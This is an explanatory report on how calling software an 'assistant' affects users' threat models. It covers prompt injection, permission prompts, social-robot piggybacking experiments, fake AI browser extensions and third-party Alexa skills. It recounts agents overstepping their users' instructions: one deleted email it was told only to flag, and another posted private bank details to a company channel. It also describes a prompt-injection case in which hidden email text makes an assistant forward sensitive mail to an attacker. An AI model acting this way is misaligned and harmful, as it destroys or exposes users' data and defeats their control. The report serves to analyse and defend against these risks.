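# How the assistant label changes users' threat models for software

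## Threat models, permissions and the word assistant

Companies sell a growing range of software as a helper that acts for its user. The term *assistant label* covers any name, role or description that presents software this way, such as assistant, copilot, agent, teammate or AI employee. Many products with these labels are also *agents* in a technical sense, meaning AI software that takes actions such as sending email, editing files or buying things, as well as producing text. People may take different precautions with a helper than with a tool. They may let it do more, check it less, or explain its failures differently.

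How people guard themselves depends on their *threat model*, their working account of what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and what would be lost. Security researchers are supposed to write theirs down but don't always. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 permission systems for AI agents, six of which came with no threat model. Ordinary users' threat models are unwritten and tend to be incomplete. Participants in *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of agents that operate web pages, were unsure what the agents did with their data. Some guessed that it was used for training or stored on cloud servers, but had no evidence for either guess.

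### Five ways an email assistant can do harm

An email assistant illustrates a fuller threat model. The user connects it to an inbox, where it reads and sorts incoming mail, drafts replies, and perhaps sends and deletes messages without asking. The idea dates back to at least 1993, when *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described a "mail clerk" that tracked where its user filed each message and then offered to do the filing. The user could lose the privacy of their own and other people's correspondence, the messages themselves, and often control of other accounts, since many services send password resets by email. The loss could come from five sources.

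Even when the software works as its maker intends, the vendor may use the mail in ways its owner did not expect. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examines OpenAI's launch of an agent that reads email and calendars through "connectors". Data from the connectors could end up in the product's long-term memory, and OpenAI had turned on training with users' data by default, except on enterprise, team and student plans. Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026) reports that Google revised its privacy policy in October 2026 to make clear that it could personalize ads with information that users share through its Personal Intelligence feature.

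The user deals with one brand, but the assistant may hand parts of the job to tools that other companies run. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers an autonomous personal assistant, allows for "engaging third parties on your behalf". In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), the researchers told participants that such tools may be malicious, may be compromised by attackers, or may dishonestly collect more data than they need.

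An outsider can make a non-malicious assistant act against its user's interests. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, gives the standard example. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant reads it, collects sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. This attack, called *prompt injection*, works because the model receives the user's instructions and the attacker's text through the same channel and cannot reliably separate them. It requires an agent that can read private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world, all of which an email assistant does routinely.

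An impostor can publish an app or browser extension under a well-known assistant's name and trick users into giving it access to their inboxes. This can happen even if the real assistant has no flaws and its vendor has done everything right.

Finally, the assistant may do harm that nobody intended. On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her real inbox and told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the instruction apparently dropped out of the model's working memory and the agent began deleting. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. In *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, Heaton (2026) retells how Shane Mac, who runs a software company, gave a "CFO" agent read-only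 access to his personal bank accounts and told it to report to him in a private group chat. It posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses in a company channel with a similar name, which it could reach because all his agents shared the same connections. SmarterArticles also describes an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2 percent of test cases.

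These five sources need separate defenses. Requiring the assistant to ask before it sends anything helps against hidden instructions and honest mistakes, but not against a vendor that holds the mail on its servers. Checking who published an app stops only impostors. The question "do you trust your assistant?" therefore combines several questions. A label that suggests a well-meaning helper could plausibly draw users' attention to whether the software is competent and away from the companies and strangers, but this is a conjecture that needs evidence about what people do.

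### Access, inspection and reports

Some of that evidence comes from the access people grant, usually by answering a *permission request*, a prompt that asks them to allow access to data or approve an action. Heaton describes employees who click "Allow" for an AI assistant just as they would for a calendar app or a mileage tracker. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the potential damage from any failure grows with the trust and permissions a user has granted, so this one click limits how much damage a later failure can do. Platforms sometimes control access too. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports that Google announced new controls in late November 2026 on how AI assistants reach Gmail, and that business customers and developers complained the change could make agents harder to build.

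*Inspection* means checking what a system did or produced before relying on it. Maes and Kozierok designed their agent to allow this. The agent computed a confidence level for each action it predicted, made a suggestion if the level was above a "tell-me" threshold, and acted without asking if it was above a higher "do-it" threshold. Users set both thresholds for each type of action, so they could require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse. They could also call up a report of what the agent had done by itself, though this only helped users who opened it. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar concern about approval prompts, which some users ignore or click through, leaving an "illusion of oversight". Habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt that someone has seen many times, makes this worse.

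An *incident report* is an account of a failure sent to someone who can act on it, such as a vendor, employer, regulator or public database. The way people explain a failure affects whether they send one, and some explanations don't blame whoever designed the product. Yue called her failure a "rookie mistake", which blames the user. Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, expects "my AI agent didn't flag this for me" to become a stock excuse that blames the software.

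Many studies measure trust with a questionnaire instead. That is weaker evidence, because someone can call an assistant trustworthy and still read every draft before sending it.

### The word and what comes with it

A product called an "assistant" usually also has a personal name, a voice, a role with duties, more freedom to act, and real usefulness. Suppose people in a study give "Emma, your email assistant", which speaks and answers mail unprompted, twice as much access as a silent "mail filter" that sorts messages into folders. The word "assistant", the voice or the name could be the cause. Emma may also need more access because it does more work, in which case people have made a sensible trade and haven't been lulled into it. Researchers can attribute the difference to the whole package, but not to any single feature. To isolate the effect of the word, they have to keep the software and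 its behavior the same and change only the word, or vary each feature independently so that every combination occurs. Because stories about AI entangle autonomy and sentience, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) similarly separates the two. Both belong to *mind perception*, the degree to which people credit a system with planning and feeling.

*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) shows how much the separation can matter. In its experiment, 56 students ranked 12 items by their value for survival in a desert, discussed the items with a computer, and ranked them again. The computer presented the same information to everyone. The experimenters told half the students that they belonged to the "blue team" with a teammate called the "blue computer", and the rest that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". Independently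 of that, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that they would be judged on their own work alone.

The shared evaluation changed all seven measures, including openness to the computer's influence and how far students moved their final ranking toward the computer's, while the team name changed none of them. The F-values, which compare the difference between groups with the variation within them, ranged from 4.92 to 27.90 for the shared evaluation and were all below 1 for the team name. If the experimenters had given one group both the name and the shared evaluation, and the other group neither, they could easily have concluded that calling a computer a teammate makes people follow its advice.

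Nass and colleagues were testing a broader theory, Computers Are Social Actors, which holds that people apply to computers the social rules they use with one another. Nass and Moon (2000) wrote in *Machines and Mindlessness* that people do this "mindlessly", and other work in this tradition found the effect even in people who denied that a computer deserved such treatment. If the theory is right, users might feel it is rude to check the work of software in a helpful role for treachery. The role might also hide the people behind the product. Sundar and Nass (2000) asked in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* whether users respond to the machine itself or to an unseen programmer. Someone who responds only to the machine may leave the vendor out of their threat model.

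The theory's best-known result has not held up well. In the original politeness experiment of 1994, a computer tutored students, tested them and praised its own teaching. The ten students who then rated it on the same machine gave it 5.6, as if to spare its feelings, while the ten who used an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and got 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar suspects that the effect occurs with new technology and fades with familiarity, though participants today may also assume that all computers are connected, and so have been polite in both rooms. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects the theory to hold for chatbots, which are newer and give richer social cues. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) is more cautious,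 because the early experiments typically used single sessions with fixed-rule machines, whereas current chatbots remember and adapt to their users.

With 56 participants, the teammate study could have missed a moderate effect of the "blue team" label. Heyselaar calculated that reliably detecting a medium-sized difference between two groups would require 128.

### Shneiderman and Maes on the word "agent"

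In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated two ways of using a computer and the word "agent" itself. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, had coined the term *direct manipulation* for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effect at once, and can reverse it. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, built software agents, which are programs that know a user's habits, take the initiative, and keep running while the user does something else. She chose "agent" because the software acts on a person's behalf, as a travel agent does, and avoided "intelligent" and "autonomous" because she thought those words caused even more problems. She argued that users were overloaded and needed to delegate. Computers were getting more complex and their users less trained, and there were jobs, like fixing a car engine, that she would not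 want to do herself however good the interface.

Shneiderman argued that words like "agent" and "smart" mislead designers, who then leave out things that users need. He also argued that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents "undermines human responsibility". He offered to show numerous press articles that held the computer responsible for failures, which he said are always caused by a programmer or an operator. Maes answered that people should take responsibility for their agents, and that she did not see why the problem was specific to agents rather than to software in general. *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) presented both sides to a conference audience. In her position statement there, Maes contrasted cooperating with an agent and "taking responsibility for every move the computer makes", which fits badly with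 her answer.

Neither of them had tested whether the word changes what users do. Although they were billed as opponents, both wanted users to understand the software and stay in control of it. Maes also limited her claims to applications where mistakes do little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page. An agent that can empty an inbox falls well outside that limit. Her other safeguard, letting trust grow gradually with experience, doesn't fully cover this case either. Yue's workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox before it was used on the much larger real one, so its good record was evidence about how it performed under the test conditions.

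### Appropriate suspicion

Distrust also has drawbacks. Shneiderman noted that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms tend to switch off automatic systems they cannot predict, even when those systems could have helped them. Users need *appropriate suspicion*, meaning doubt that distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones, rather than general distrust.

Suppose an email assistant makes 100 requests and 10 of them are harmful, such as one to forward bank statements to an unknown address. Three users respond differently.

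| User | Harmful requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 90) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Refuses selectively | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| Refuses nearly everything | 9 | 81 | 18 |

The selective user and the near-total refuser both refuse 90 percent of harmful requests. But the near-total refuser also refuses 90 percent of harmless ones, and could expect the same result from refusing nine requests in ten at random. Subtracting the share of harmless requests refused from the share of harmful ones refused measures how well each user tells the two apart. The selective user scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the near-total refuser and the user who approves everything both score zero.

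Counting correct decisions hides this. Because harmful requests are rare, the user who approves everything gets 90 out of 100 right, the same number as the selective user. Counting only the harm caught would make a warning look successful if it turned the first kind of user into the third. A fair test of any remedy therefore has to report the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests.

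When harmful requests are rare, good judgment also becomes tiring. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful, the selective user, with the same skill, would refuse 9 harmful requests and 99 harmless ones, so 11 of every 12 refusals would be false alarms.

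## Gaining access in a helpful role: a delivery robot and fake AI extensions

An impostor in a helpful role needs someone to give it access to a building or a browser. A field experiment at Harvard measured how often people let a robot into a building, and security companies have since documented fake AI assistants that reached hundreds of thousands of browsers.

### The robot at the dormitory door

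On evenings in March 2016, Serena Booth, then a Harvard undergraduate, placed a robot outside two student dormitories, Quincy House and Pforzheimer House, and had it ask passers-by to let it in. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. The dormitory doors opened only with an authorized card, and signs at every entrance discouraged *piggybacking*, which means following an authorized person through a door with that person's consent. Less than a week before the study, students had received an email warning them about thieves who got in this way.

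The robot was a knee-high wheeled TurtleBot with a camera. A hidden operator steered it, followed events through live video and audio, and chose its lines from a short script, but passers-by could not tell whether it was acting on its own. *In automaton we trust*, an article from Harvard's engineering school, names Booth as the operator. As people approached, the robot said in a synthesized male voice, "Hello! Would you let me in?" If they ignored it, it added "Please?" It could also answer yes or no and give its name, Gaia.

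In a second version, the same robot posed as a delivery agent for Robot Grub, a start-up the researchers had invented. It carried a clear box etched with the company's web address and containing a large box of cookies from a real local shop. After its greeting, it said, "I am making a delivery." In a third version, the plain robot stood inside the building and asked to be let out. The researchers assigned people to the versions at random and afterward interviewed those who were willing. 108 people took part in 72 trials, either alone or in groups of two to five.

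| Version | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asking to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Delivery robot asking to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Plain robot asking to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |

Is the gap between 3 in 16 and 16 in 21 more than luck? A Fisher exact test gives the answer by holding the totals fixed. Thirty-seven people met one of the two robots alone at the entrance, and 19 of them let it in. If the disguise made no difference, chance alone would decide how many of those 19 had met the plain robot, and the probability of any number *k* would be

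P(k) = C(19, k) × C(18, 16 − k) / C(37, 16),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r people from n. The expected number is about 8. The probability of exactly 3 is 0.00064, and of fewer than 3 about 0.00004. A two-sided test also counts results at least as improbable in the other direction, here 14 or more, which add 0.00014. The total is a p-value of about 0.0008, so luck is a poor explanation.

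The size of the effect is much less certain. The observed gap is 57 percentage points, but because the sample is so small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 25 to 75 points.

Groups let the delivery robot in only slightly more often than the plain one (p = 1 on the same test). They had admitted the plain robot so often that the disguise could raise the rate only a little. The disguise may work mainly on people who are alone, but Booth and colleagues found no significant difference between its effects on individuals and on groups (p = 0.202).

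### What the disguise changed

The disguise gave the robot a helpful role, but it also gave it cookies, a brand and a plausible reason to enter, which the robot stated aloud. The brand used the name of a shop students knew and had a website that the researchers had built. Residents might also have assumed that someone upstairs was waiting for the food. The experiment therefore tested all of these factors together rather than the helpful role alone.

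The interviews suggest that people's decisions depended partly on whether the robot had a clear reason to enter. People who met the plain robot called the situation "weird" and couldn't work out its purpose. Some saw no harm in leaving it where it was. Nobody who met the delivery robot mentioned an unclear purpose, and almost all of them thought it was delivering cookies. Many of the 13 people who left the plain robot outside may therefore have been indifferent rather than cautious. If so, the delivery disguise worked mainly by giving people a reason to let the robot in, since there was little suspicion to remove.

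The trust ratings fit this reading. After the encounter, participants rated their trust in autonomous systems from 1 to 5. People who had met the plain robot alone at the entrance averaged 3.10, and those who had met the delivery robot averaged 3.06. Stated trust was nearly the same for the two versions, though behavior differed greatly. However, the question was about autonomous systems in general, not this robot.

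A better-controlled experiment would keep the box and the cookies and change only what the robot said about its job. It could also include a robot with an equally clear purpose that did nothing for the residents, such as one sent to read the electricity meters. An earlier evacuation experiment that Booth and colleagues describe comes closer to testing a written label. All 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated emergency, and several said its lit sign, "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT", had made it seem legitimate. But this evidence is self-reported, and the experiment had no unlabeled robot for comparison.

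### Bombs and swipe cards

In 15 of the 72 trials, someone described the robot as a possible bomb, either at the door or in the interview. People still helped it through in 13 of those 15 trials (7 of 8 with a person alone and 6 of 7 with a group), compared with 29 of the other 57 (51 percent). Booth and colleagues call this a "trend" toward helping (p = 0.078). In another version of the abstract, they wrote that people who thought of a bomb were "just as likely" to open the door as those who did not.

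According to the paper's methods section, the interviewers asked people who had helped the robot about their concerns or hesitations, but asked people who had refused why they refused. The first question invites a list of worries, so the interviews don't show that fear of a bomb makes people more helpful. Participants also declined the interview in 18 trials, so some fears probably went unrecorded, and a few people may have thought of a bomb only when asked. Still, at least some participants who had just let the robot in could name a deadly threat it might pose. Booth and colleagues suggest that residents assumed someone else, such as the security guard on duty, would deal with the problem.

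Only one participant asked whether the robot was authorized. A member of a group at Quincy House asked the plain robot, "Do you have swipe?", meaning a card for the door. The robot repeated its request without answering, and the group let it in. Another student, more sensibly, ran to the security guard. The guard knew about the study and let both of them in, but the researchers counted the student as having refused.

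The third version of the experiment was meant to show how much security mattered to people, because letting a robot out of a building is less risky than letting one in. Forty percent of people let the robot out and 19 percent let it in, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.181), so Booth and colleagues concluded that people were "as likely" to do either. That conclusion is too strong, because with 10 people in one condition and 16 in the other, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

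### How far the result travels

The participants were mostly students at one university, and they met one model of robot when any talking robot at the door was a novelty. Many took photographs, and one woman admitted she had let the delivery robot in just to post the video on Snapchat. The researchers excluded about ten people who had already heard of the study and moved between dormitories to find people who hadn't. The delivery robot got in 7 times out of 11 at the first dormitory and 9 out of 10 at the second, so location may have mattered a little, but the main results remained significant with the first dormitory alone.

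The experiment had no human impostor for comparison, and a student carrying pizza might have done as well as the robot or better. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts, around 1999. The study also had no delivery robot with permission to enter, so it measured how often people admitted an unauthorized robot, not how well they could distinguish it from an authorized one.

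A rougher experiment found a similar result. Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020), in *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, placed Pepper, a humanoid robot, near the secured entrance of a building in Ghent, Belgium. The lower floors were open to the public, but staff had strict instructions not to let anyone into the secured areas. Of 20 people, eight let the plain robot through, eight ignored it, and four challenged it and refused. When the robot carried a pizza, it got in every time in about a dozen encounters. Kaspersky, a security company that took part in the research, said staff seemed less inclined to question the pizza robot's reasons for entering.

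This was a small pilot, and it also had confounds. The researchers ran the pizza version around lunchtime, and a robot with its hands full obviously needs someone to hold the door. As at Harvard, the robot's job, the food and the practical reason to help were combined, so their effects can't be separated.

### From BonziBUDDY to fake chatbots

Software in a helpful role collected people's data well before chatbots. In 2004 the US government sued Bonzi Software at the request of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunctive, and Other Relief* describes BonziBUDDY as "intelligent agent software" that put an animated purple gorilla on the user's desktop. The gorilla offered shopping advice, jokes and trivia, according to the FTC. To get the software, users filled in a form with their name, street address, email address,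 age and interests. The government alleged that Bonzi knowingly collected such data from thousands of children without their parents' consent. Bonzi settled for $75,000 without admitting a violation.

The dispute was over Bonzi's own data collection. Bonzi was not posing as another company and, according to the complaint, did not pass the children's data to anyone else. The record also doesn't show that the gorilla persuaded children to fill in the form. On the same day, the FTC announced a $400,000 settlement with UMG Recordings, which had collected similar data through ordinary registration forms on music websites.

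The fakes of 2025 and 2026 posed as other companies' products or as generic AI tools. Most of the well-documented ones are browser extensions, small programs that add features to a browser. An AI extension often puts a chat panel beside the open page. It has to read the page to summarize it, so it requests permission to read the contents of websites, commonly all of them. That permission can also expose email, company documents and conversations with other chatbots.

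The largest documented case involved two copies of a genuine AI sidebar made by the company AITOPIA. According to OX Security's *900K Users Compromised*, one copy had over 600,000 users and the other over 300,000. Both worked as advertised. They asked users to allow the collection of "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data", then sent full ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the addresses of all open tabs to an outside server every 30 minutes. OX Security, which sells software security tools, identified the copies by examining their code and the data they sent, and reported them to Google on 29 December 2025. The more popular copy had Google's "Featured" badge at the time. Neither is still in the Chrome Web Store, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats*.

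Microsoft reported in March 2026 that users could at first turn off the fake AI extensions' data collection, but later updates turned it back on. Microsoft also saw activity from the extensions in more than 20,000 organizations.

Another operation used about 30 extensions, which Kahllon's *AiFrame*, a February 2026 report from the security company LayerX, traced to a single operator by their shared code, permissions and servers. They posed as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and various writing or translation tools, and had over 260,000 users between them. Fifteen could read the email that a user had open in Gmail. The panel that users saw was a web page on the operator's server, so the operator could change what the extension did without submitting an update to the store. After Google removed one extension in February 2025, an identical one appeared under another name within two weeks. DomainTools'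 *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* reports that the operation has continued with new extensions that request broad and unnecessary permissions.

Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025) of Palo Alto Networks searched more systematically. For *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, they collected 5,551 extensions released between January and mid-September 2025 with AI-related words in their names or descriptions. They screened each one's publisher, reviews, code and network traffic, then checked the suspicious ones by hand. They found 154 previously unreported malicious extensions, 2.8 percent of the total. One imitation of DeepSeek was harmless in its first two versions and became malicious in an update, so a user who carefully inspected either of those versions when installing it would have found nothing wrong.

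One of their examples, Supersonic AI, is harder to judge. This email assistant, which had 26 users, sent the text of opened messages to its own server, including a login code. The researchers classify this as theft, but many legitimate email assistants also send messages to a server, where the model writes the summary or reply. A user who watched the traffic would see much the same thing in both cases. To tell them apart, the user would need to know who ran the server and what they did with the mail.

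Impostors were still using the names of AI products in late 2026. In June Microsoft (2026) exposed an extension that imitated Perplexity, an AI search engine. It had over 10,000 downloads and a rating of 4.7 out of 5, according to Clubic's *Vous avez installé cette extension Perplexity sur Chrome ?* (2026). The Hacker News' *Malicious Perplexity Chrome Extension Intercepted Searches and Address Bar Input* (2026) explains that the extension sent searches and every character typed into the address bar through an attacker's server before showing real results. Google removed it from the store, but people who already had it remained at risk, according to Malwarebytes' *Fake Perplexity Chrome extension spies on your searches* (2026). Other impostors did not use the extension store. Markovic (2026), in *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware*, describes data-stealing programs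 that carried the names of Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. Fadilpašić (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude imitated in fake ads that steal credentials*, reports on a scheme to take over advertisers' accounts.

### Why install counts don't measure the label

Seetharam and colleagues cite install counts as evidence that attackers are successfully exploiting interest in generative AI. The counts show that some fake extensions reached many browsers, but they can't show that the assistant label was the reason.

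The biggest problem is the lack of a comparison. Nobody knows how many people would have installed the same extensions under a plainer description, or how many saw the listings and moved on. People who wanted ChatGPT in a sidebar got it, so they may have installed the extensions for that function rather than because of the helpful role. Someone who installs a fake Perplexity extension may also be trusting the brand, as a victim of a fake banking app trusts the bank, and testing for that would need a separate comparison.

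Kahllon's list provides a rough check, because all the extensions on it had the same code. Two were called "AI Sidebar", and one had 9,000 installs while the other had 50,000. "AI Email Writer" had 64 and "Email Generator AI" had 881. Six of the 32 extensions account for about 90 percent of the installs, while 19 had fewer than 1,000 each. All of them were presented as some kind of AI helper, so something else must explain the differences, perhaps search placement, time in the store or the "Featured" badge that several of them carried.

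Install totals are also an unreliable measure of how many people chose these extensions. Removing one of the AITOPIA copies opened the store page of the other, so the two totals may include some of the same people. Microsoft found that some AI-driven browsers had downloaded these extensions without the user's explicit approval. In those cases, the extension's name may have influenced only the browser's choice.

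An extension can gain broad access without the assistant label. *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that ModHeader, an extension that developers use to modify web requests, had 1.6 million installs when Google and Microsoft pulled it in July 2026, after researchers found that it could harvest users' data. That is more installs than the AITOPIA copies and Kahllon's list combined. ModHeader had a different audience and history, though, so the comparison doesn't prove that the label has no effect.

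A store could measure the label's effect by showing visitors the same harmless extension under randomly chosen descriptions, such as "AI assistant" and "page summarizer", and recording how many installed it and which permissions they granted. Until someone does this, it is easier to defend the claim that the assistant role makes broad access seem normal. A request to read every page would look odd from a calculator, but an assistant that summarizes whatever the user is reading needs that access. Posing as an assistant therefore gives a malicious extension a plausible reason to ask for it, just as delivering cookies gave the robot a plausible reason to be let in.

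### Proof of sender and authority

Neither the students nor the extension users had a reliable way to check who had sent the helper and what it was authorized to do. Most of the evidence they could easily find came from the impostors. A suspicious student who looked up Robot Grub would have found its website. The privacy policies of the AITOPIA copies mentioned AITOPIA, so a search for that name would have led to a real company. Google's badge was independent, but its text, "Follows recommended practices for Chrome extensions", doesn't identify who receives the data.

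Proof of who sent the robot or made the extension has to come from somebody the impostor doesn't control. The resident who ordered the cookies could confirm the delivery, and an AI company could list its official extensions on its own website. These checks would expose something using a false name, but not a genuine assistant that an attacker had altered.

Even a robot or assistant from a genuine sender can exceed its authority. A delivery robot may be allowed into the lobby but not the bedrooms, and an assistant may be allowed to read one page on request but not every open tab twice an hour. These limits also have to hold after the first check, because several of the fake extensions changed their behavior through updates or from a remote server.

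Booth and colleagues concluded from the swipe-card question that access systems should check the credentials of both the robot and any person operating it. With such a system, residents would no longer have to choose between admitting every robot that carries cookies and turning away real deliveries.

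## Alexa: one name for many companies

Even a genuine assistant from a well-known company can pass its user's words to other companies. Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, does this whenever someone uses a *third-party skill*, an add-on that another company makes and runs. The Alexa store holds more than 100,000 skills, most from outside developers, according to *Privacy by Voice* (Sabir, S.B. and colleagues, 2026). Skills let people play games, order a Lyft or do everyday banking with American Express.

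### Who receives the words

For *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*, Major, Huang and colleagues (2020) built a bedtime-story skill called "I'm going to bed". A request to it travels like this:

1. The user says "Alexa, open 'I'm going to bed'", and the Echo sends a recording to Amazon's servers.
2. Amazon's software turns the speech into text, matches it to a skill, and picks out what the user wants along with any details, such as a name or a date.
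3. Amazon sends this information to the developer's program, which usually runs on a server that Amazon does not monitor.
4. The program returns a reply: "Time for a bedtime story! First, what's your name?"
5. Amazon's software reads the reply aloud in Alexa's voice.

If the user answers "Benji", the name takes the same route, so Amazon and the developer both learn it. The developer gets a transcript but no recording, as Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*. The skill continues to handle the conversation until the user leaves the skill, for example by saying "quit".

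A skill can also get information from the user's Amazon account, such as an address or phone number, or from an account with another company, such as Google. Both require the user's consent on a screen, but a skill can ask for information aloud without that consent. *Do Users Really Know Alexa?* (Zhang, Vardhan and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical skill, Symptom Checker, that requested no permissions but asked users for their full names. It disappeared from the store soon after the researchers reported it to Amazon.

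Amazon reviews skills before publishing them, but it doesn't require the source code, and developers can change their programs afterward. In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues analyzed 90,194 skills and found that a developer could publish under any company's name. They found no substantial abuse of names resembling those of other skills.

Users get few signs that another company has joined the conversation. Alexa's voice stays the same, and the light on the Echo turns blue during third-party skills but also during some of Amazon's own functions. Users may not even know they have opened a skill, because almost any phrase can be a skill's name. Major and colleagues built a skill that opened when someone said "Alexa, please go away", which 55 percent of the people they surveyed thought was impossible.

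### The survey of 237 people

In spring 2019 Major and colleagues surveyed 103 university students and 134 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They first asked whether Amazon programs everything Alexa says, and 62 percent wrongly thought it does. Participants then watched a video of the bedtime-story skill, and 41 percent said that only Amazon would know Benji's name. When asked to explain their answers, only a quarter showed that they understood the developer received the name directly. Others discussed whether Amazon would share the name, apparently assuming that only Amazon had it.

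The researchers then explained third-party skills and checked that participants understood, excluding 51 people who failed these or other attention checks. The rest watched five videos and said whether each showed a built-in function or a third-party skill. They also listened to five system messages and said which were real.

| What participants saw or heard | Correct answer | Share who got it right |
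|---|---|---|
| Alexa tells a joke | Built-in | A majority |
| Jeopardy, a quiz game with its TV host's voice | Third-party skill | 80% |
| Baseball scores | Third-party skill | 33% |
| Turning on parental controls | Third-party skill | 3% |
| "You seem to be disconnected from Wi-Fi…" | Fake message | 11% |

The researchers created the last two themselves. Alexa had no spoken command for parental controls, so a skill could offer one and pass for part of the system. Anyone who followed the Wi-Fi message would have held down a button and started a hard reset of the device. Nobody had to act on the message, so the survey measured what people believed, not whether they would have pressed the button.

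People also made mistakes about Amazon's own functions. Before the explanation, only 47 percent correctly said that Amazon alone would know that a user had added a rubber ball to an Amazon shopping cart. So some participants may have been guessing rather than applying a firm belief that Alexa and Amazon were the same thing.

### Did experience make people worse?

Major and colleagues were surprised to find that people who knew Alexa better seemed more likely to be wrong. Among Alexa owners, 69 percent thought Amazon programmed everything it says, against 56 percent of non-owners. Among the 41 frequent users, who had owned an Alexa for at least a year and used it several times a day, only 22 percent recognized the baseball skill, and 56 percent thought only Amazon knew Benji's name.

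This finding is less secure than it looks, because students and online workers answered very differently. The paper reports a p-value of 0.0000186 for that difference on the first question. A value that small indicates that answers depended on the group, though Major and colleagues concluded the opposite. Given the totals, a standard chi-squared test produces that value only if 48 of the 103 students (47 percent) and 100 of the 134 online workers (75 percent) were wrong.

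Most of the owners were online workers: 101 of 122, with only 21 students. If owning an Alexa made no difference within either group, the expected number of owners with the wrong answer would be

21 × 48/103 + 101 × 100/134 ≈ 85.

The actual number was 84. The gap between owners and non-owners can therefore be explained entirely by where the researchers found them.

All 41 frequent users were online workers, while the full sample also included the students. Even without that difference, the gap for the baseball skill (9 of 41 right, against 70 of the other 196) could easily be chance (p = 0.13). But frequent users did better than the full sample on the shopping-cart question, with 66 percent right. Long use hadn't taught people who was speaking, but the survey doesn't establish that it misled them.

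### The developer's name on a screen

Major's participants judged recordings, but *Hey Alexa, Who Am I Talking to?* (2022), a study led by Aafaq Sabir, had active Alexa users listen to and interact with real skills through the official app. Most still failed to identify the developer and assumed that Amazon had made the third-party skills. They also couldn't tell which skills Alexa would start automatically.

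Zhang and colleagues tested the signs meant to warn users, such as permission prompts and login pages. In 2020, they surveyed 124 Alexa users and interviewed 41 others, who installed and used skills during the interview. When asked who had requested a skill's permissions, 71 percent of the survey group answered Amazon or Alexa. Nobody chose the correct answer, the third-party skill. For links to outside accounts, 100 of 107 people named Amazon or Alexa.

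The hands-on group did somewhat better, perhaps because they had just used the skills. Of the 28 people with valid results for account linking, nine knew the outside developer had gained access. In the permissions test, 20 of 28 did not realize the skills weren't Amazon's. One participant said, "I am talking to the Echo device and it is sold by Amazon."

Alexa's voice alone is unlikely to explain these results, because the survey excluded people who installed skills only by voice. The remaining respondents had used a website or app where a skill's page names its developer. The permission prompts began with phrases like "Allow this skill to access". People could read such a prompt correctly and still be wrong about who would receive their data, because they thought the skill belonged to Amazon.

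Well-designed login pages did help users understand what they would be sharing, though this didn't tell them who would get it. 32 of the 36 people shown Amazon's page for linking an account understood its warning, compared with 11 of the 38 shown the page from Best Buy, an electronics retailer.

### Five older adults and a single Alexa

Cuadra and colleagues looked more closely at how people come to see many companies as one. Their qualitative study covered five people aged 62 to 85 who lived alone in New York, so it can show what some users believe but not how common the belief is. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers lent each participant an Echo with a screen. After at least five weeks, they interviewed the participants using cards that named a type of data and a possible recipient, and asked whether it would be appropriate to send the data to that recipient.

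The participants treated Alexa as a single entity. One woman blamed the device when Spotify's free service wouldn't play the song she asked for, and others were annoyed with it when Spotify played advertisements. The researchers had chosen Spotify as the default music player, which may have made Spotify's role harder to notice than if participants had installed it themselves.

Most participants thought of Amazon as a shop or delivery service, and none associated its employees with developing or monitoring Alexa. In the earlier surveys, people credited Amazon with other companies' work, but these participants seemed to see Alexa as separate from every company, even the one that made it.

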